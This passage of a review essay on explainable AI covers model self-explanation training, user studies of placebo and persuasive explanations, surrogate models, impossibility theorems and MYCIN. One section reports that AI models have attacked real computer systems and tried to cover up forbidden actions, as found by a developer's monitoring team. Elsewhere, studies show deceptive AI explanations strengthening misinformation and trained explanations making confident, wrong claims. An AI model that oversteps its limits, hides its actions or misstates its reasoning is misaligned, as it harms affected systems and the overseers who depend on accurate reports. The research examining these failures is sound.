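The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation and asked, for example, whether its description of the function would change if someone renamed the parameters. The model answered yes or no, and training rewarded the answer that matched the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, using experiments run by a much stronger one. They also trained the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, which ran the experiments on itself.

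Both models became substantially better at predicting their own behaviour. The improvement extended to conversations from a different source and to the hint test, which was not used in training. Earlier attempts to train models to explain themselves faithfully had mostly used hints, and had led to little improvement outside hint tests.

As far as anyone can tell, the trained models were not introspecting. On new investigations, they did about as well as Opus 4.8, an outsider that had only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for models' own explanations, but their outsiders had seen only a single answer, whereas the outsiders here had studied the results of many experiments. An outsider with enough evidence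 about a model's behaviour may be able to make up for any advantage the model has.

Training models to write explanations worked less well than training them to make yes-or-no predictions, which are not explanations. The large model's accuracy at recognising that a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the small model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific statements about what would change the output, and many of these were wrong. A user would probably find such statements persuasive.

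### What developers use these tools for

Despite these results, developers are adopting tools that turn activations into text, largely because chains of thought are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

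The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which circumstances drove its decision. Investigators can test whether a circumstance affected the decision by rerunning the model with only that circumstance changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names. They have no comparable experiment for what the model was "thinking", and people are most tempted to believe a readable description of a model's activations when they have nothing to check it against.

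## When does a person understand an explanation?

Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations by having one language model predict another. But the 2018 definition asks for explanations that people can comprehend, and people may use an explanation quite differently from a language model. Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so researchers measure something close to it. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and sorted the measures into six groups. Most of the evidence about understanding comes from three measurements:

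- whether people feel that they understand, according to their own ratings
- whether people can predict what the model will do, which is the usual test of simulatability
- whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

Different tests of understanding often give different results. An applicant who hears "refused for three missed payments" may feel fully informed and still wrongly predict the next decision. A loan officer who knows that the system decides by postcode can predict every output, but that doesn't help the officer judge which applicants would repay.

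### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's formula and weights, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers matched the two versions to give the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

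For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction *m*, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |*m* − guess of *m*|

deviation = |*m* − own estimate|

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best. Those who saw all eight weights predicted it worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. But being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those whose eight-feature formula was hidden. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

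The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though it showed them how much each bathroom added. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result. The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price, but participants without any model gave lower estimates. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than those who did not, and people without a model made the smallest errors.

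Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula took up so much attention that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Their later experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could see the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come from where people direct their attention, and asking for their own judgement first is a simple remedy.

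Even with full attention, a person needs to know both how the model treats bathrooms and how buyers treat them to catch such an error. The formula provides only the first. The participants were members of the public, but an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom immediately.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from social psychology, where Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people often accept an empty reason for a small inconvenience. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested placebo explanations on 30 users of a program that recommends food. Real explanations made users trust the program more, and placebo explanations had the same effect.

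Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared people's satisfaction with explanations to how much they learned from them. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension, given that person's expected lifespan, benefits and marital status. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group got no explanation. Another got placebo explanations, such as the statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third got informative explanations, such as the statement that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

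| Group (63 people each) | Average error in practice, years | Average error in the test, years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group did significantly better in the test than the placebo group, which did no better than people who had received no explanation. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent that gave them. The informative group's advantage over people with no explanation was less clear. It earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in average error could have been due to chance.

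The ratings had some value, since people who did well in the test also tended to say that the explanations had helped them, but they may simply have been judging their own success. The explanations were about pensions rather than the workings of a model, so the experiment shows only that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people have learned a subject. It is probably a poor guide to whether they understand a model too. Shymanski and colleagues describe work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding highly after seeing explanations of individual outputs, then lowered the rating after a test of what they knew.

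People can sometimes recognise an empty explanation. In an image-recognition task by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps led to significantly different levels of confidence. People can easily see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a photograph, but a newcomer to pensions has no way to know what an empty sentence leaves out.

Many researchers still measure understanding by asking people to rate their own. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's outputs, with and without a text written by a language model. They rated both their understanding and their trust higher with the text. A placebo text might have raised the ratings too, so they do not establish that anyone understood the charts better.

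People can prefer an explanation that is less helpful for predicting what an AI system will do. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people used explanations of a software agent to predict its actions. On average, those given a decision tree answered over one more question correctly than those given a text, but participants preferred the text.

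### Do explanations improve decisions?

The broadest recent answer comes from a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which statistically combines experiments from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. People given an AI output with an explanation did better than people given no help (4,589 participants). Explanations added little compared with the output alone (7,706 participants), so most of the benefit came from the output.

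Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a greater risk of bias reported larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that present similar cases.

An average gain can also hide a loss. When a person chooses between two options with an AI's help, the share of correct decisions is

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

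where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* is the share of its right outputs that the person follows, and *w* is the share of its wrong outputs that the person follows. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, so it raises *w*. Suppose the AI is right in 70 per cent of cases:

| Situation | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
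| Output alone | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| An explanation makes people more trusting | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| An explanation helps people spot errors | 85% | 75% | 67% |

In the middle row, people let more of the AI's mistakes through but make better decisions overall, because they agree with the AI more often and it is right more often than they are. This is a poor result for a lender or hospital that employs people to catch the mistakes, and for anyone whose case the AI got wrong.

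Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something close to this pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had the language model GPT-4o predict whether a person earned more than a given income or whether a student passed a course. It was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. They then asked 320 people to make the same judgements in 20 cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

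The explanations did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions, but they made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. A gain of two points, as in the table, would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size, so accuracy may have changed slightly. Marusich and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not. However, exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extreme texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so persuasiveness was not the only thing that varied.

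People also often rely on AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. They would have done much better by copying the AI. The explanation left them more confident but did not persuade them to copy the AI when it was right.

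People might learn to use explanations better if they found out which of their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave participants this feedback in any condition, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every case and found no clear benefit from explanations, but their participants saw only 20 cases, far fewer than a loan officer handles in a month.

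Some researchers save time by using language models in place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate how far a forecast of household energy use was from the truth by choosing a range. With the data, the feature attributions and the forecasting model's overall accuracy figures, the models chose the right range 41.7 per cent of the time. When they also had a fluent written explanation, they chose correctly 39.2 per cent of the time. In another test, such explanations seemed to make the models worse at recognising forecasts based on abnormal inputs. These results resemble those from studies of people but cannot replace such studies, since nobody knows whether a fluent text reassures a language model for the same reasons it reassures a person.

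### Expertise, time and purpose

Averages also hide differences between audiences. In the experiment on predicting a software agent, decision trees worked best overall, but people with little computing experience predicted better from one version of the text. Confalonieri and Guizzardi point out in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) that every explanation relies on background knowledge. Someone who lacks it has to look for it elsewhere or may draw false conclusions.

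Experts in the subject can have the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians and reports higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34. These results look more encouraging than Haag's, but some of the gains may come from the AI's output rather than the explanation. In one study, for example, clinicians' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent when they received AI assistance that included explanations.

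Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations frequently increased their trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should, but some led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

Checking an explanation takes time and effort. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance in a few studies to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI gave a wrong answer and reported low confidence in it, explanations of the individual output reduced over-reliance among people low in this trait but increased it among people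 high in it. This is surprising. Perhaps people who enjoy reasoning are also good at finding reasons to accept what they read, but this is a guess.

The same explanation can be useful to one expert and useless to another because they need it for different purposes. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that recommends a change in medication and gives attributions of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. An engineer can use these numbers to check the model. A nurse needs a justification for why the change makes sense for this patient, and the numbers don't provide one, no matter how much training the nurse has in attributions.

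### Decision trees with more general concepts

If understanding depends on what people already know, an explanation should be easier to use when it is built from familiar concepts. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. They used an ontology, which is a formal map of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. An ontology of universities might state that every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person.

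They trained one neural network on loan applications and another on records of heart disease. They then used a program called Trepan to build a surrogate of each network in the form of a decision tree. At each branch, Trepan normally asks about the feature with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's output. The researchers changed the program so that it favours general concepts:

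adjusted gain = gain × log(concepts under the feature) / log(concepts in the ontology)

In a small ontology of 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has a count of 2, so a feature linked to it keeps only 27 per cent of its gain. A feature linked to "entity", which has a count of 12, keeps almost all of its gain. A feature missing from the ontology keeps none and cannot appear in the tree.

The 63 participants used both types of tree without knowing which was which. They classified cases, judged statements about which features could affect an outcome, and looked for an action that would change an unwelcome decision.

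| Task | Correct, ordinary tree | Correct, ontology tree | Time, ordinary tree | Time, ontology tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

People also felt more confident with the ontology trees in the first two tasks and rated them as easier to understand. So feelings and performance improved together, unlike in the pension experiment. The ontology trees were slightly smaller, but their advantage in the first two tasks remained when the researchers controlled for complexity. Most participants were well educated, and 28 of the 63 had doctorates. Many were students, friends or acquaintances of the researchers, so a wider public might find both types of tree harder.

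The experiment gives only indirect support for using familiar concepts, because the researchers assumed that general concepts are more familiar without measuring what participants knew. It also tested how well people could use the tree, but not how well they could predict the network. The loan trees had a fidelity of about 93 per cent, so someone who applied one perfectly would still mispredict the network in about 7 of 100 cases.

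The ontology hardly changed fidelity, which fell from 92.75 to 92.64 per cent for loans and from 89.25 to 88.17 per cent for heart disease. But it changed which reasons people saw, because the loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education. A small loan tree built with it left both out and used gender first. If credit history was one of the network's main reasons, participants who found this tree easy to use did not learn that from it.

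### Concepts that people lack

A model may also rely on patterns that people have no concept for. Chess is a good place to look for them because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that influenced its play. They kept the concepts that seemed absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

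They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. The players first solved chess positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally solved new positions of the same type. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final set of positions than in the first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so ordinary practice may account for part of the improvement.

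The study measured simulatability, or how well people could predict the model's output, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play. Learning to predict a much stronger chess player is also a way to make better decisions in chess. Learning to predict a lender's model does not necessarily improve a loan officer's decisions, because the officer also learns to reproduce the model's mistakes.

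The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new shared words. If a model divides up the world differently from people, describing one of its concepts with an existing word will make people think of the wrong thing. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model two new words, one that controls the length of its answers and one that makes them more varied.

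In these demonstrations, a machine learns a word for something people want. Teaching people a word for something a machine has discovered is harder and has less evidence behind it. A new word alone would be little better than a placebo. To find out whether someone has learned the concept, a researcher would have to ask them to apply it to new cases, as the grandmasters did. Learning such a concept also takes time and expertise that a refused loan applicant cannot be expected to have.

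### Explanations in people's own terms

The alternative is to translate a model's reasons into concepts that people already use. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) do this for a classifier that detects fake product reviews. They warn that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which many researchers praise for faithfulness, can produce a "gloss of transparency". Readers feel informed when they see a few highlighted words, but genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlights mostly reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to them. Even if the model did rely on those words, readers could not use them to judge the next review.

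Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees looked for details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotion and the reviewer's likely motives. The researchers included these cues in instructions for a language model, which produced the explanations. A group of 166 people found these explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive than highlighted words.

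The warning is sound, but the remedy has the opposite risk of producing explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. The language model's instructions direct it towards cues that people find meaningful, and the classifier may have used different ones. For example, an explanation that mentions a lack of personal detail would be unfaithful if the classifier had relied on word frequencies. The evaluation cannot rule this out because it measured people's opinions of the explanations, and people can also rate a placebo explanation highly. Naveed and colleagues themselves note that free text may persuade people too much.

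How far unfaithful explanations persuade people seems to depend on the task. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems with explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, got a different result when they asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which was plausible but had little to do with how the AI worked. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants generally stuck with their own intuitions.

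Most people have opinions about pop songs, so they can disagree with a stated reason. They rarely have comparable intuitions about a credit score or a scan of their own lungs, which makes them less able to reject a bogus explanation.

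## Can an explanation be both simple and accurate?

Explanations that people find easy to use usually leave something out. The small loan tree in the ontology experiment, for example, left out credit history. Rudin argues that a simple surrogate must disagree with its black box on some inputs, because if the two always gave the same output, people could use the surrogate and would have no reason to keep the black box.

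If a surrogate agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box, and that high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, should be made with models that people can understand. She also prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, since they may compute the outputs quite differently from the black box.

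The argument holds for surrogates, which return an output for every input, but it does not show that every short explanation is false. "The model would have approved you at an address outside this postcode" is exactly true of the lender's model, because it covers only one change to one application. The argument also does not establish how much a surrogate's errors matter.

### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists learn a lot from models they know to be false. The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It assumes that gas molecules don't interact. Real molecules do, and the more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for this. But under many conditions the interactions barely affect the result, and a student who learns the simpler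 law understands something about gases.

He reconstructs the critics' case against methods such as LIME as follows:

1. The explanation computes its outputs in a different way from the black box.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, because the gas law has both faults too. Drawing on the philosophers Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Michael Strevens, he describes three benefits of an idealisation like this one. It makes a model simple enough to grasp. It can also show that something is unimportant by setting it to zero, as LIME does when it greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face. And it can remove real causes that obscure the one of interest. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite population of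 asexually reproducing bats to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Both assumptions are false, but they make it easier to see how bats gain in the long run from returning favours.

Fleisher also treats these benefits as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation rather than a mere mistake, but the missed-payments surrogate has all three. It is simple, gives the postcode no weight, and draws attention to a pattern that lenders care about. He acknowledges that the signs can mislead, and he requires a local explanation to agree with the black box on most of the altered copies of the case. The surrogate fails this requirement because its output does not change when the postcode does. The check on altered copies therefore exposes the bad explanation, and the comparison with physics does not help.

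He argues that nothing in principle prevents a false model from providing understanding, but he concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered and that successful uses may currently be rare.

### What a simplification may distort

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adopts Strevens's stricter condition that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to what is being explained. Ignoring the interactions between gas molecules meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature. Her example of a failure is a 2021 nitrogen pollution model from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, so the assumption had to be dropped.

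One of her tests for AI explanations makes the condition precise. Let *X* be the features of a case, *b* the black box, and *I* the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every set *Y* of features in *I*

Removing any combination of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the output unchanged. The missed-payments explanation fails this test because it treats the postcode as irrelevant, yet the model would approve all 28 people without the postcode. "Refused because of your postcode" passes because removing the missed payments does not change the output.

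A false explanation can also pass. Suppose the lender's network also gives small weights to 40 other features, which even together can never push a score across the threshold. "The model looks only at your postcode" would then be false in the same way as the gas law. It would misdescribe the computation, but not in a way that could affect a decision, so an applicant could safely rely on it.

The test needs to be paired with a brevity requirement, since an explanation that lists every feature as relevant passes automatically. Even the two together are not always enough. If an applicant has both a default flag and an address flag, and either is sufficient for refusal, the explanation "the default flag" passes and is as short as possible, but the applicant will be refused again after clearing that flag. What an explanation may leave out therefore depends on how people will use it, which is why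 Sullivan begins any evaluation with the explanation's purpose.

Sullivan considers LIME and SHAP likely to fail the removal test, though she knew of no experiment that had applied it. In one comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature. Like Mittelstadt and his co-authors, Sullivan worries that recipients do not know where an explanation stops being accurate, and she wants the explanation to make its limits clear.

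### A limit on complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a general version of the claim that something has to give. Four conditions cannot all hold:

- The task is complex.
- The AI performs it well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

An explanation is completely faithful here only if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

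The theorem measures performance by perplexity, 1/*Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output *y* for the input *x*. Lower perplexity means better performance. An AI that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, or 3 bits on a logarithmic scale. The theorem measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, *C*(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it.

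The inequality is

E[−log *Q*(*Y*|*X*)] + E[*L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*Y*|*X*)] + *c*

E is the average over cases, |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, *L* is the largest number of bits needed to store a character, and *c* is a constant that is the same for every AI. Apart from small corrections, the AI's log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least as large as the complexity of the correct outputs.

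The proof relies on data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities and use them to design a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for *y* is about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits long. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct *y*, so in total they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces *y*.

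A model with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a full table of its decisions has that many rows. The column of correct decisions can be treated as one long output that an AI has to produce. If the column has no pattern, the shortest program for it is about 1,048,576 bits long. An AI that produces it with near certainty has a log perplexity close to zero, so a complete explanation must also be about that long. Reading one row a second without a break would take 12 days. But if the correct decision is always to refuse people with feature 7 and approve everyone else, one sentence covers every row. The minimum length of a complete explanation therefore depends on how irregular the table is, not just on its size.

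Suzuki and Wang need to assume only that very long explanations are not understandable, not that short ones always are. For example, a language model's code and parameters explain its behaviour completely, but even a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. By their estimate, a person can read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading it all would take seven years without sleep. A long explanation with a regular pattern does not avoid the problem, because one could replace it with a short explanation, which the theorem also rules out.

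### What the theorem leaves open

No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can work out the limit for medicine or lending. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter. They point out that computers wrote poor text until developers built very large models, which is some evidence for this.

Complexity that comes from chance does not make an AI hard to explain. The best an AI can do at predicting fair coin tosses is to give heads and tails a probability of ½ each, and that rule completely describes an AI that does so. The inequality still holds because the perplexity is high. The theorem requires a long explanation only when the correct outputs are complex but the AI can predict them.

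The theorem also covers complete explanations of single outputs. This matters for a chatbot's essay but hardly for a loan decision, because a single "refuse" has almost no complexity. "The model refuses this application with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation by the theorem's definition, though no applicant would accept it as one, because the definition concerns only which outputs the AI gives and how often, not its reasons. Suzuki and Wang note that counting a model's internal states as part of its output extends the result to them.

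Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. This is right for complex tasks, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, "A different postcode would have changed this refusal" can be true even though it omits nearly everything about the lender's network. The theorem also sets no limit on explanations that are almost completely faithful. Accepting a few errors might shorten an explanation a lot or hardly at all, and Suzuki and Wang leave that question for future work.

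### Limits on feature attribution

Partial explanations can mislead even when they satisfy attractive mathematical conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attributions that are complete and linear. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline cases. The attributions are also linear, so if a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

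The difficulty is visible in models with only one feature. Three models score loan applicants on monthly income, and a higher score makes approval more likely:

| Monthly income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 euros | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,100 euros | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If these three incomes are the baseline, each model's average score is 0.5. An applicant who earns 1,000 euros also scores 0.5, so income gets an attribution of zero in all three models. Yet a pay rise would help this applicant under model A, make no difference under model B and hurt them under model C.

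Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, then for any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant's data, some model in the class has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance at judging whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the feature matters at all. In the language of statistical tests:

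specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of finding no response when there is none. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin achieves ½ for each, and no use of the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

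People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might still work for the networks that people train in practice. The researchers checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the feature mattered. LIME and simpler local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

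Despite this result, Shapley values still correctly divide up the score according to their definition, but that is not what a refused applicant wants to know. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. For very small changes, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) is reliable. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. A lender can easily test a higher income this way, but an applicant usually cannot.

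*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to separate features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, but attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the two-flag refusal, for instance, giving the full 1 to the pair would avoid the misleading ½ for each flag.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

A lender can avoid all these difficulties by using a readable model, provided that it predicts well enough. Rudin rejects many developers' belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful features such as age or income. She reports that when such data is well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models, such as neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as short lists of rules. For example, a list of three rules about age and past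 crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

Making a model easier to understand can even improve its predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

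Simple models are also harder to misuse. COMPAS requires roughly 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, independently of one another, a form of that length has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and with a readable model they could see it for themselves.

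Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can make these models readable in some ways without losing accuracy. Fleisher reports that many developers think neural networks also have a significant advantage in translation and game playing.

The 2026 theorem helps to explain the pattern. A readable model is a short and completely faithful explanation of itself, so it cannot perform well on a task whose correct outputs are both complex and predictable. Translation is probably such a task. Predicting loan repayment may not be, because repayment depends heavily on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that even a complex model cannot predict from the application.

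Rudin's evidence on structured data dates from 2018 and 2019 and comes partly from her own projects, so it does not settle how today's best black boxes would compare with simple models. A lender can train both kinds of model on its own records and test them on the same past applicants. Companies that sell scores have little reason to do this, since few customers would pay for each use of three rules they could apply by hand. Rudin considers this a major obstacle that only policy can overcome.

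## Must an explanation also justify the output, and how can a knowledge base do that?

The reasons that led a model to an output can differ from the reasons that make the output right. If a lender switches to a model made of three readable rules, there is no doubt about how it reaches a decision. But a refused applicant can still ask why anyone should refuse people with three missed payments, and the rules don't include a reason.

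Suppose fingerprints prove a defendant guilty, but a juror votes to convict because of the defendant's accent. There are good grounds for the verdict, but the juror did not use them. Philosophers of knowledge similarly distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. Likewise, the lender had an accepted ground for refusing the 28 applicants with three or more missed payments, but the model used their postcodes instead.

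The builders of expert systems faced this problem in the 1970s. They could read every step of their programs, so they knew exactly how each output was produced and could see what an explanation of those steps still lacked.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, using if-then rules that its builders obtained from specialists. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examines rule 543 in detail. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the rule concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the rule supports each conclusion, where 1 means definite.

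MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism, it tried rule 543, which depended on whether the patient was taking steroids. A second rule could settle this if the patient's immune system was not suppressed. A third could establish that it was not suppressed if the patient was not a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. MYCIN then asked the doctor whether the patient was a compromised host.

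When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule that needed the answer. Each further "why" moved one rule closer to the original goal, so the third led to rule 543 and the search for the organism. "How" went in the other direction. If a doctor asked afterwards how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it showed the rule behind that conclusion and the last question it had asked before reaching the conclusion.

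These answers were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran, but they could still fail to give a doctor a good reason for what the program did. Clancey points out that MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids just because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543.

### What the rules left out

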